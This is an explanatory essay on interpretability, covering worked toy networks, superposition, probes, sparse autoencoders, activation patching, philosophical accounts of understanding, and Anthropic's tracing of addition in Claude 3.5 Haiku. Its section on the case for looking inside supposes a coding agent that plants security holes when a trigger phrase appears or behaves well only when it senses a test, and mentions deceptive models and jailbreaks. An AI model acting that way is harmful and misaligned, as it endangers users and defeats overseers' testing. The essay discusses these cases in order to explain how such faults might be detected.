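# Whether inspecting an AI model's internals yields understanding of its behaviour

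## Neural networks, their internals and the ways of studying them

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Current chatbots, coding agents and image generators all run on neural networks. Their makers can print out every number involved but often cannot explain why a system gave one answer and not another. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, contrasts this with ordinary software, which does what it does because a programmer wrote it that way. He describes the inside of an AI model as "vast matrices of billions of numbers". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), every frontier lab (a company that builds the most capable models) now has a team whose job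 is to work out what its own AI is doing.

A neural network's internals are its weights and activations. Weights are numbers, set during training, that determine how the network turns inputs into outputs. They stay the same from one input to the next. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes while processing a particular input.

### A network small enough to work by hand

Suppose a network has to score film reviews and receives only two facts about each one: whether the word "good" occurs (1 if it does, 0 if it doesn't) and whether the word "not" occurs. The score should be 1 for "good", −1 for "not good", and 0 for any review without "good". Two neurons are enough. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. That last step goes by the name of ReLU, and without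 it any stack of neurons would amount to a single weighted sum. Call the neurons A and B:

A = ReLU(good − not)

B = ReLU(good + not − 1)

score = A − B

| Review contains | A | B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "not" only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| both words | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| neither word | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The columns for A and B hold the activations. The weights are the multipliers in the formulas, all 1 or −1 here, and the constant in B also counts as a weight. A and B make up a layer, a group of neurons that work side by side and pass their results to the next stage. In this example, reading the internals fully explains the network, since A signals praise and B signals negated praise.

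Training can find such weights, so nobody has to pick them by hand. If the weight from B to the score starts at 0.5 and all the others already have the values above, the network gives 0.5 on "not good", where the right answer is −1. The squared error is 1.5² = 2.25. The slope of that error with respect to the weight is 2 × 1.5 × 1 = 3, where the final 1 is B's activation. Training moves the weight a small step against the slope. A step of a tenth of the slope, for instance, moves the weight from 0.5 to 0.2 and reduces the squared error to 1.44. Each further step on this example closes a fifth of the remaining gap, so after twenty steps the weight is about −0.98. Real training adjusts all the weights together over an enormous number of examples. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) that it designs the rules of training but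 not the specific behaviours that result.

### Language models

A language model is a network that predicts text. The text is cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token is turned into a long list of numbers. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each list passes through dozens of layers, and each layer adds to it twice. First, attention heads add information from other positions in the text. Then a block of neurons processes the list at each position separately and adds the result. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, calls the running total the residual stream and treats it as a shared channel between the components. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can ask how much each component contributed to it.

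At the end the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again to get the next. An answer of 500 tokens therefore takes about 500 passes through the same weights, with new activations each time. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token position computes about 131 million residual-stream values for a text of 1,000 tokens, not counting the values inside the attention heads and the neuron blocks.

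### Why neurons make poor units

Size would be a manageable problem if each neuron had one meaning, as A and B do, but neurons often have several. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They argue that it responds to whiskers and eyes, to furry legs, and to shiny car fronts, rather than to some subtle quality that cats and cars share. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. These neurons also make the weights hard to interpret, because one weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible relations.

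The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting the concepts overlap. For example, a layer of two neurons (leaving out the ReLU step) can represent three concepts by giving each its own direction, 120 degrees apart: dogs (1, 0), cars (−0.5, 0.87), violins (−0.5, −0.87). Every concept changes the first neuron, so that neuron doesn't correspond to any single concept. A later layer can still recover the concept by multiplying the two activations by the corresponding numbers in each direction and adding the products. For an image with only a dog in it, this gives 1 for dogs and −0.5 for both cars and violins, and a ReLU turns the negative values into zeros. When a dog and a car appear together, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and dogs and cars each register at only half strength.

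Such collisions do little harm as long as concepts are rare. If dogs and cars each appear independently in one image out of a hundred, they appear together in one out of ten thousand. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, gives rarity and some tolerance for interference as the two conditions for superposition, and infers that frequent or safety-critical concepts may require cleaner directions. More dimensions also help a great deal. Olah and colleagues point out that a space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles.

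It is still unclear how far real models work this way. Elhage and colleagues developed the account in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) using small artificial networks. They expected real networks to show superposition too, but were much less sure about the particular geometry. Barez and colleagues still consider superposition a hypothesis for large language models, partly because polysemantic neurons can also form in a network that has enough neurons for all its concepts.

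Researchers have largely moved from studying neurons to studying features. A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to some concept and influences the output. It is most often a direction, like the three above. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers credit with producing a particular behaviour. Olah and colleagues describe one in which a car detector combines window features at the top of an image region with wheel features at the bottom. In the review network, the route from both words through B to the score is a circuit for negated praise. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by finding such computations and testing them by intervention, which means deliberately changing an internal part to see how the output changes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues,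 2025) compares this work to taking apart an engine, with researchers breaking the network into components, proposing what each one does, and then checking the proposal.

### Tools for studying internals

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, sort tools for studying neural networks by whether the researcher only observes the network or also alters it. Observation can show that an activation correlates with a concept or an output, but researchers have to change the activation to find out whether it affects what the network does.

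A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. They run the model on labelled inputs, such as true and false sentences, store the activations at one layer, fit the classifier to them, and measure its accuracy on inputs they held back. High accuracy is good evidence that the activations contain the information, but no evidence that the model uses it. If the review network had an extra neuron C that copied the input "not" and had a weight of zero to the score, a probe on C would detect "not" every time, even though C had no effect on the score. A flexible probe can also score well by learning the task itself, so careful studies train the same probe on random labels and report how much better it does on the real ones.

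Probes find only concepts that the researcher thought of beforehand. A sparse autoencoder doesn't require the researcher to choose concepts in advance. It is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Its encoder gives every feature a strength, and its decoder multiplies each feature's direction by that strength and adds up the results. In the standard version, training minimises the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt activations, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths. With the directions from the earlier example, strengths of 1 for dogs, 1 for cars and 0 for violins rebuild the activations (0.5, 0.87) exactly, but so do strengths of 2, 2 and 1. The first set sums to 2 and the second to 5, so the penalty steers training towards the first, which uses fewer features. A person or another AI model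 then looks at the inputs on which a feature is strongest and proposes a name for it. The name is a guess based on correlation, which an intervention has yet to test.

Circuit discovery studies the connections in a network, which researchers draw as a graph whose nodes are attention heads, neuron blocks or features. One automatic procedure works backwards from the output. It replaces the signal along a single connection with the signal from a different input, measures how much the output changes, and deletes the connection if the change falls below a threshold. The remaining connections form the candidate circuit. A much faster variant estimates all these effects from the slopes that training also uses, so it predicts the results of interventions without performing them. Other methods swap the neuron blocks for a more readable substitute network and trace the features active on one prompt.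 The resulting graph directly describes only the substitute. Researchers judge a circuit's faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches the computation the model actually performs, by testing whether the behaviour fails without the circuit and whether the circuit can produce it alone.

The simplest intervention is ablation, which means removing a part. Setting B to zero on "not good" raises the score from −1 to 0, so B contributed to the score. The result depends on what replaces the part. Replacing B with its average over the four possible reviews, 0.25, gives a score of −0.25. If ablating a part changes nothing, the part may still have been contributing, with another component making up for its loss.

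Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe three runs in activation patching, which swaps activations between two inputs. In this example, the clean run uses the input "good", with A = 1, B = 0 and a score of 1. The corrupted run uses "not good", with A = 0, B = 1 and a score of −1. The patched run uses "not good" again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with its value from the clean run. Overwriting A gives 1 − 1 = 0, which restores half of the difference between the two scores. Overwriting B instead gives 0 − 0 = 0, which also restores half. Restoring the full difference requires overwriting both, so a researcher who tried only A would find a real cause but miss that B has an equally large effect.

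Steering means adding a chosen pattern to a model's activations to change its behaviour in a particular way. A common way to get the pattern is to take the average activations on inputs that show the wanted behaviour and subtract the average on inputs that show the opposite. For A and B that gives (1, 0) − (0, 1) = (1, −1). Adding half of this pattern while the network processes "not good" moves the score from −1 to 0, and adding all of it moves the score to 1. If steering changes the behaviour as intended, that is evidence that the pattern has a causal influence on it. Whether it is evidence of anything more is disputed.

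### Behavioural study

Behavioural study examines a system only through its inputs and outputs. It requires no access to weights, so outsiders can do it. It includes study of the "reasoning" text that many models write before they answer, because that text is output, even though it may look like a view of the model's internals.

The standard test of a model is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an answer key, scored by the share the model gets right. Benchmarks cost little to run and make models easy to compare. They show which types of task a model succeeds at, but not what in the task it responded to. The International AI Safety Report 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly, describes an "evaluation gap" in which benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world.

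A researcher can test causes by changing one thing in the input, such as the applicant's name on a CV, and leaving the rest alone. In the review network, adding "not" to "good" lowers the score by 2, while adding "not" to a review without "good" does nothing, so the effect of one word depends on the other. This test doesn't require opening the network, but it also doesn't show how the network gets from input to output. A different network, in which a neuron P copies "good" and the score is P − 2B, gives the same scores as the original on all four combinations of the two words. If the inputs are word counts instead of ones and zeros, however, a review with two "good"s and one "not" gets −1 from the original and −2 from the other.

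Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, is a search for inputs that make a system fail, such as prompts that get a model to give help it normally refuses. People do it by hand, and increasingly other models do it too. Finding one such input proves that the failure is possible, but finding none proves less, because a language model has too many possible inputs to try them all. The review network has only four, while a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of twenty tokens.

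### What is in dispute

Some hold that understanding a behaviour requires knowing the mechanism that produces it, and Amodei considers it basically unacceptable to deploy very powerful systems without understanding how they work. Others expect to learn more from studying behaviour, training and large-scale patterns. In VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook*, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor rejects the idea that people must fully understand a system's internals to use or regulate it responsibly. Still others emphasise interaction with the system and contestability, the ability of affected people to challenge a system's decision and have it changed.

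Researchers disagree on four questions about inspecting a model's internals. The first is whether the methods find the right answer in cases where researchers already know it. The second is whether the evidence supports only one explanation, and whether a person could understand that explanation. The third is whether inspection reveals anything that studying behaviour would miss. The fourth is whether being able to change a behaviour at will means understanding it.

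## What counts as understanding a complex system

People who disagree about whether inspecting a network yields understanding often mean different things by "understanding". Philosophers and scientists have proposed several standards, and a description of a system can meet one while falling well short of another.

Suppose a sealed box reads a string of 20 bits, each a zero or a one, and lights a lamp when the string's parity is 1, meaning that it contains an odd number of ones. One person has a table showing whether the lamp comes on for each of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible strings. Another knows the parity rule. Both can predict the lamp perfectly, but most people would say that only the person with the rule understands what the lamp does.

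### Prediction and what-if questions

If understanding a system simply means predicting it, the table and the rule show equal understanding. Prediction is an attractive standard because anyone can test it, and success doesn't depend on how insightful an explanation feels. But something can predict a behaviour well without helping to produce it. A speedometer's pointer, for example, predicts a car's speed very accurately but doesn't make the car move. Van Bree (2023), in *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience*, uses this example to argue that predictions show understanding only when they are based on the parts that produce the behaviour.

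Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, sets a higher standard, requiring an explanation to show how the outcome would change if conditions were different. The textbook account of the electric field around a long charged wire does this by deriving the field strength, E = λ / (2πε₀r), where λ is the charge per unit of length, r the distance from the wire and ε₀ a constant. Doubling the charge would therefore double the field, and doubling the distance would halve it. The same method gives the field around a charged sphere and also shows that swapping a copper wire for an iron one makes no difference.

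For Woodward, a what-if statement counts only if it describes what would happen under an intervention, a change that can affect the outcome only through the factor under test. A storm often follows a fall in the barometer, but only because a drop in air pressure causes both. Moving the needle by hand doesn't bring on a storm. On this account, being able to answer a range of what-if questions about interventions is enough for an explanation, even if it cites no law of nature.

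Someone with the parity table can answer many what-if questions. To find out what would happen if the seventh bit were different, they look up another row. But the table has no rows for 21-bit strings, while the rule covers strings of any length. The rule also immediately implies that changing a single bit always changes the answer, whereas confirming this from the table would mean comparing 10,485,760 pairs of rows. Neither the table nor the rule helps with questions about the inside of the box, such as what the lamp would do if somebody cut a particular wire.

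### Repair and levels of description

In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) imagines biologists trying to repair a broken transistor radio with the methods they use on cells. They obtain many working radios, open them, sort the hundred or so components by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. One researcher traces the music to a long metal object (the aerial) and names it the Most Important Component. Another finds that some radios play without it but need a graphite object instead, and the two camps argue until someone discovers the switch that determines which object matters.

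The biologists end up with a complete catalogue of the radio's parts, their connections and the effects of removing each part. They can use it to replace a component that looks burnt, but they probably can't fix a radio whose adjustable components are out of tune, because that fault doesn't change how the parts look or connect. According to Lazebnik, an engineer could fix it because engineers use a standard language of circuit diagrams, which records a component's electrical value but not its colour.

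The story is a satire, but two neuroscientists later tried something similar in earnest on a microprocessor. The story also points to a weakness of repair as a standard, since replacing a burnt part takes hardly any understanding. People can also control many systems without knowing how they work.

Suppose the parity box develops a fault and always treats the seventh bit as 0. It then gives the wrong answer for the 524,288 strings in which that bit is 1. Someone with either the table or the rule could notice this pattern but couldn't find the broken part, because neither describes how the box works. The box might keep a single running bit and flip it whenever a 1 comes in, count the ones and check whether the total is odd, or store the whole table and look up the right row.

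The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of description. The computational level covers what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. Van Bree illustrates the levels with computer memory and DNA. Both store information for later retrieval, and both use symbols that the larger system reads out according to rules. They have little in common physically, since computer memory holds its symbols in transistors on silicon and DNA holds them in four kinds of chemical base. In van Bree's view, describing a mechanism requires linking an algorithm to the parts that carry it out.

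The parity table and the rule both specify what the box computes, but neither explains why anyone would want it. Which of them describes the algorithm depends on the box. If the box stores all its answers, the table correctly describes how it works, while the rule gets every answer right but describes a count that never takes place. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make the same distinction for neural networks in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They use the term "behavioural faithfulness" for matching the network's outputs, as opposed to faithfulness to its intermediate steps.

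Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) observe in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* that many studies of model internals locate a neuron or circuit that affects a behaviour and treat this as a mechanistic explanation, without specifying what the component does. They compare this with research on speech. Neuroscientists had long known where the relevant brain circuits were, but understood the parts of those circuits better only after proposing the computational steps involved in processing speech.

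### Seeing consequences, compressing and explaining

The philosopher Henk de Regt ties understanding to skill. According to a review of his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without calculating them exactly. Someone who knows the parity rule sees straight away that reversing a string can't change the answer, and that joining two odd strings makes an even one. Nobody would see either fact by leafing through the table. But intelligibility depends on the person's skill, and a child who hasn't learned about odd and even numbers would get nothing from the rule. In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, de Regt and Dieks (2003) add that the theories scientists find intelligible change over time. Lord Kelvin, for instance, thought the test of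 understanding in physics was being able to make a mechanical model, but quantum theory later made that test untenable.

Understanding also seems to involve compression. Wilkenfeld argues in *Understanding as Compression* (2019) that one person understands a thing better than another, in a given context, to the extent that the first can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate description. Wilkenfeld recalls a fellow student who memorised an entire logic proof for an exam. Forgetting even a trivial step in the middle would have left the student lost, whereas an experienced logician remembers a few main ideas and reconstructs the rest.

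The owner of the parity table is in the student's position. If one answer becomes unreadable, a person who treats the other 1,048,575 rows as separate facts cannot restore it. With the strings in a fixed order, the answers alone take up 1,048,576 bits. The rule "Answer 1 if the number of ones is odd, otherwise 0." has 51 characters, or 408 bits at eight bits per character, which makes it about 2,570 times shorter.

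Yet a short description can be useless. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file doesn't obviously give anyone more understanding than the original file does. Wilkenfeld's answer is that compression counts only if a person could use it. That seems right, but it means we can't judge who understands more from file sizes alone, since the answer also depends on human psychology. Another objection is that people can understand single events without compressing anything. Wilkenfeld's six-year-old daughter understands why her father came home late when she hears that a meeting ran long. Wilkenfeld replies that the account is comparative. Her mother, who has sat through such meetings, can work out much more from the same sentence and so understands the lateness better.

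Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, puts explanation before all of these abilities. On this view, a person understands why something happens if and only if they grasp a correct explanation of it. Grasping an explanation takes more than knowing it. Someone may have heard from a reliable source that Newton's laws entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion and still not see how Kepler's laws follow. In *Grasp and Scientific Understanding* (2024), Strevens describes grasping a property as, roughly, the ability to recognise instances of it. A feeling of insight isn't enough for understanding either. Young-earth creationists can tell a detailed causal story in which a flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year, but because the story is false, they don't understand how the canyon formed.

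By this standard, the owner of the table has over a million true statements but no explanation. The rule explains why a given string is odd or even. Unless the box keeps track of odd and even in some way, though, the rule doesn't explain why the lamp came on. If the box stores its answers instead, the lamp comes on because the stored answer for that string is "on".

### A copy of the weights

A network can compute parity too, with a single layer of 20 ReLU neurons. Each neuron adds up all 20 bits and subtracts a constant, which is 0 for the first neuron, 1 for the second and so on up to 19. The output is the first activation, minus twice the second, plus twice the third, and so on with alternating signs. If the string contains three ones, the activations are 3, 2, 1 and then zeros, and the output is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. With four ones, the output is 4 − 6 + 4 − 2 = 0. The network consists of 400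 input weights, 20 constants and 20 output weights, or 440 numbers in total.

In this tidy form, a reader can more or less work out the method from the numbers, but training doesn't have to produce it. Tripling one neuron's input weights and constant while dividing its output weight by three leaves every answer unchanged, as does shuffling the neurons. Someone given 440 untidy numbers could calculate the output for any string without knowing that the network works by counting.

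| Standard | Table of answers | One-line rule | Copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the answer | Yes | Yes | Yes, by running it |
| Answering what-if questions | For other 20-bit strings | For strings of any length | For other inputs and for changed weights, by running it |
| Repairing the system | Reveals wrong answers | Reveals wrong answers | Can replace the whole network, but doesn't show which weight is at fault |
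| Marr's levels | What the system computes | What the system computes | Implementation |
| Seeing consequences without calculating | No | Yes | No |
| Compression a person can use | No | Yes | No |
| Grasping a correct explanation | No | Yes for the answers, not necessarily for the workings | No, although every step is there |

The copy allows experiments on the inside of the network, which the table doesn't. It is also much shorter than the table, so measured in bits, the weights compress the network's behaviour very well. But they don't meet Wilkenfeld's standard, because a person can work things out from them only by running them.

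Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that they have every weight of a trained network and can inspect anything it computes, yet neither they nor anyone they know feels able to say how it tells a cat from a dog. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) consider the complete record of a network's calculations on an input, which they call the straightforward explanation. They accept it as a valid explanation because it is accurate, causal and testable, but not as a good one, because it is extremely complex, treats every input separately and predicts nothing new.

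### Truth and useful simplifications

The one-line rule is incomplete even for the tidy network. If one input is 2 and the other 19 are 1, the total is 21, which is odd, but the network outputs −1. The claim that this network computes parity is therefore false if it is meant to cover all inputs. It is much less clear that someone who relies on the claim fails to understand the network.

The philosopher Catherine Elgin has argued that understanding doesn't need literal truth and sometimes results precisely from idealisations that depart from it (as reported in Grimm 2006, *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge*). For example, physicists explain the behaviour of gases with a model in which molecules exert no long-range forces on one another, although real molecules do.

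Strevens replies that such a model, properly interpreted, makes a true claim. Setting the forces to zero means that they make no difference to the approximate truth of Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume. Biologists who assume an infinite population are likewise claiming that population size made no difference to the spread of a trait. The explanation is correct if these claims are true. On this view, saying that the network "computes parity" is short for saying that it "computes parity when every input is 0 or 1", which is true.

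Elgin and Strevens disagree about whether a simplified statement has to be true, but both need a way to separate harmless simplifications from damaging ones. Interpretability researchers can carry out Strevens's test. For example, a sparse autoencoder never rebuilds activations perfectly, so researchers replace the model's original activations with the rebuilt ones and measure how well the model still performs.

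The result depends on the behaviour they measure. Suppose the parity box gives a wrong answer for one of the 1,048,576 strings. The rule is still right for more than 99.9999% of the strings. The exception makes no difference for most purposes, but it is all that matters to someone who wants to know whether an attacker could fool the box.

The philosopher of science Emily Sullivan argues that when scientists use a machine-learning model to study something else, such as a disease, the main obstacle to understanding the disease is a lack of evidence connecting the model to it, not the model's complexity. A critic could answer that such evidence is hard to collect without knowing what in the data the model responds to. Sullivan's claim is about using a model to understand the world, which can succeed even if the model itself remains obscure.

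Lillicrap and Kording doubt that useful simplifications exist for everything a network does. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to play it without losing. Nobody has found anything comparable for Go. Physicists can summarise a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable, whereas each cell in a brain may carry traces of its own history. Recognising objects also takes many particular facts, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. This is a strong argument against a short account of a whole model, but it has less force against short accounts of particular behaviours. Lillicrap and Kording themselves allow that a simplified model of how people move their eyes could be useful.

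### Degrees, questions and persons

The standard for understanding depends on the setting, even for a single question such as why the Earth orbits the Sun. In *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, Wei (2026) gives the example of a child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going round. The child may count as understanding the orbit in a classroom but not in a university seminar, and a student who does well in the seminar may not count as understanding it among astrophysicists. Neither has lost any understanding, as Wei stresses, but each is judged by a higher standard in the new setting.

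Wei builds a formal logic on this idea, with numbered levels of understanding that run from minimal through everyday and scientific understanding to an ideal that requires every level. Anyone who reaches a higher level also meets all the lower ones, and one person can understand better than another why something is so. Users of the logic decide what makes one standard higher than another. The standards in the parity example wouldn't fit into a single ranking of this kind. A technician can repair the box by replacing a burnt part without knowing anything about parity, and someone who knows the rule can predict many consequences without being able to repair anything.

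Two people can therefore agree on the facts about a model and still disagree about whether anyone understands it. An engineer at a bank may say that the bank understands its loan model, meaning that the model's error rate on new applications matches the forecast. A rejected applicant may say that nobody understands it, meaning that nobody can tell them what change would have got them the loan. Both statements can be true. Once the two people agree on which question to answer, such as whether the same application from another postcode would have succeeded, any remaining disagreement is about the facts.

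### Applying the standards to interpretability

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that how researchers should divide up a network also depends on the question they are asking. Larger sparse autoencoders tend to split a feature into several narrower ones, and researchers often take this as a sign that they haven't yet found the true features. Williams and colleagues question whether a network has one true set of parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the real one. Neuroscientists can treat a neuron's firing as a basic event in one explanation and, in another, explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels. Williams and colleagues would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. This allows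 for several good descriptions at different levels of detail, but it doesn't by itself settle what to do when two explanations of the same network contradict each other.

Williams and colleagues also reject a sharp contrast between studying mechanisms and studying behaviour. Behaviour is what a mechanism has to explain, and unusual cases and breakdowns help narrow down the possible mechanisms. In the parity network, for instance, the strange output of −1 counts against a mechanism that checks whether the total is odd.

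They also see confusion in the word "feature", which researchers use both for a pattern inside the model and for the thing in the world that the pattern represents. Finding out what a model represents is a separate task from finding out where and how it does so. A similar problem affects attempts to detect lies by reading a model's "beliefs" from its activations. They cite the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that information in a model counts as a belief only if the model uses it to produce behaviour appropriate to its content.

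To choose between explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi first require a mechanistic explanation to be about the network itself, refer to things that really exist inside it, trace a continuous causal chain and make testable predictions. They then rank the explanations that qualify by their explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important. A fruitful explanation succeeds on data that wasn't available when it was proposed. To measure whether an explanation is hard to vary, they score it by taking the logarithm of the probability it gives to the observed data and subtracting a measure of its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit improves this score. Adding "except when the string starts with five ones" to the parity rule makes it both longer and wrong,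 so the score falls.

Another of their virtues, co-explanation, measures how much better an explanation accounts for observations together than one at a time. Suppose someone thinks the lamp shows either parity or its exact opposite, each with probability 1/2. Any single answer then has probability 1/2, so ten answers treated as unrelated have probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1,024. But all ten together have probability 1/2, because one answer settles the other nine. The ratio is 512, or 9 bits. If someone instead treats each row of the table as an independent fact, the ratio is 1, or 0 bits.

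Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge that circuit explanations are good at tracing causes but poor at co-explanation, since researchers mostly study circuits one at a time. Sparse autoencoder features may be too easy to vary, because some help rebuild the activations but have little effect on the model's output. These ratings are judgements, and simplicity may not be a sign of truth in this field. The simplest explanation of a box that stores all its answers is wrong about what happens inside it, and trained networks also memorise some answers.

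Compact proofs, the approach Ayonrinde and Jaburi find most promising, use simplicity in a way that is easier to check. They turn an explanation into a mathematical guarantee of the network's accuracy. Without an explanation, proving that the 440-number network always gets parity right means running all 1,048,576 strings through it. Knowing that its neurons respond only to the number of ones in a string reduces this to 21 checks, one for each total from 0 to 20. The explanation makes the proof about 50,000 times shorter, but the shortcut would be invalid if the neurons responded to anything else. As of 2025, they knew of no way to get informative guarantees of this kind for much larger models, where superposition adds noise.

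## The case for looking inside

Knowing how the parity network works makes it far quicker to prove that its answers are always right. People who want to inspect AI models hope for a similar advantage on a much larger scale, because nobody can test a language model on every input it will meet.

### Two models that pass the same tests

Suppose a company is choosing between two coding agents, A and B. Both write sound code, except that B inserts a security hole whenever a request contains a certain phrase, which happens in one request out of a million. The company gives both agents the same 10,000 test tasks. The chance that any of these tasks contains the phrase is about 1%, so B will almost certainly get the same score as A. If customers then send B ten million requests a day, it will insert about ten security holes a day.

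The company could raise its chance of meeting the phrase at least once to 95% by testing B on three million randomly chosen requests. But if B instead behaves well whenever a request looks like a test and plants holes the rest of the time, more tests won't help unless the company can make them look like real work.

In both versions, the agents behave alike on the tested inputs but compute their answers differently, and that difference determines what they do on other inputs. Such pairs are possible whenever the tests leave out some inputs. Random testing can still put an upper bound on how often a model fails under conditions like those of the test, but it can't show what the model will do when conditions change. Supporters of inspection think only knowledge of the mechanism can show that.

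Amodei applies this argument to deception. Researchers can look for deceit by talking to a model, but they can't trust a deceitful model's outward behaviour. Amodei compares this method to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may yield something but is obviously unreliable. He makes a similar point about jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to give help it should refuse. At present people discover jailbreaks only by stumbling on ones that work, but inspecting a model's internals might let them block jailbreaks systematically.

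Inspection isn't necessarily better than testing, though. Agent B's weights always contain the mechanism that detects the phrase, but its activations show that mechanism working only when the phrase is present. A researcher who studied activations on the 10,000 test tasks would miss it, as the tests did, because none of those tasks contains the phrase. The agent that reacts to signs of a test is easier to detect by studying activations, because the pattern that marks a request as a test has to be active during the test.

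In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, OpenAI researcher Leo Gao (2025) compares studying a model from the outside and looking inside it to two ways of finding a fault in ordinary software. A programmer can add lines that print certain values, run the program, and guess from the printout what went wrong. Or the programmer can use a debugger, which pauses the program and displays its variables. Gao writes that each printout gives only a few bits of information and that together they can mislead, whereas with a debugger, programmers suddenly notice wrong assumptions they didn't know they were making.

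The comparison is accurate about how many experiments a researcher can save, but a programmer chose the variables in ordinary software and usually gave them meaningful names. A researcher can see a network's numbers just as easily, but nobody has labelled them.

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, has spent years on a programme for working out the labels. He likes to say that AI systems are "grown more than they are built", so people who want to know their structure have to study it as biologists study an organism. According to Amodei's history of the work, Olah and others began with image classifiers, where they traced circuits such as the car detector, and turned to language models in 2021. Polysemantic neurons held up the work on language models until the researchers began to use sparse autoencoders. They then found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model.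 Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case they had found at most about 3%. The next step was to trace how features combine into circuits, of which Amodei expects a model to have millions.

The goal is something like an MRI scan for AI that would probably detect many kinds of faults, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. In the spring of 2025, Amodei said he would bet strongly on reaching this goal within five to ten years. He also set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

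Researchers who study networks also have experimental advantages over neuroscientists. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, points out in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that nobody can rerun a human brain under identical conditions with a few neurons changed. Researchers can easily do this with a network. For example, they can use activation patching between a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan and one about the baseball player Babe Ruth to find which parts of a model carry the information about each man's sport.

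### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

A model that answers 95 to "36+59=" might have memorised the sum, carried the one as children learn to at school, or used some other method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports what Anthropic's researchers found when they traced the calculation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024.

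Researchers replaced a model's neuron blocks with a more readable substitute containing 30 million features, graphed the features active on a prompt, and grouped those that seemed to do the same job. To label the arithmetic features, they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted the sums on which each feature was active. A feature that is active when the second number ends in 9, for example, produces evenly spaced stripes.

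The graph for 36+59 contains several parallel paths. One path estimates the sum. Features for adding something near 57 feed into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds into a feature for sums near 92. Another path computes only the last digit. Features for a first number ending in 6 and a second number ending in 9 feed into a feature for that combination, which promotes sums ending in 5. A number near 92 that ends in 5 is most likely 95, since the next candidates, 85 and 105, are 7 and 13 away. In this simplified picture, the estimate can be off by as much as 4 without changing the answer.

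It may seem odd that the last-digit path needs a feature for the specific combination of 6 and 9, as if the model were looking it up in a table. The reason lies in how features work. Each number contributes some amount to a feature's total, and the feature is active if the total is positive. Write f(6, 9) for the total when the last digits are 6 and 9. Because the contributions simply add up,

f(6, 9) + f(7, 8) = f(6, 8) + f(7, 9).

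If both totals on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be too. So a feature that was active for 6+9 and 7+8, whose sums both end in 5, would also be active for 6+8 or 7+9, whose sums don't. A general feature for sums ending in 5 therefore can't come directly from the two digits. It needs an intermediate step, which the entries of the addition table provide.

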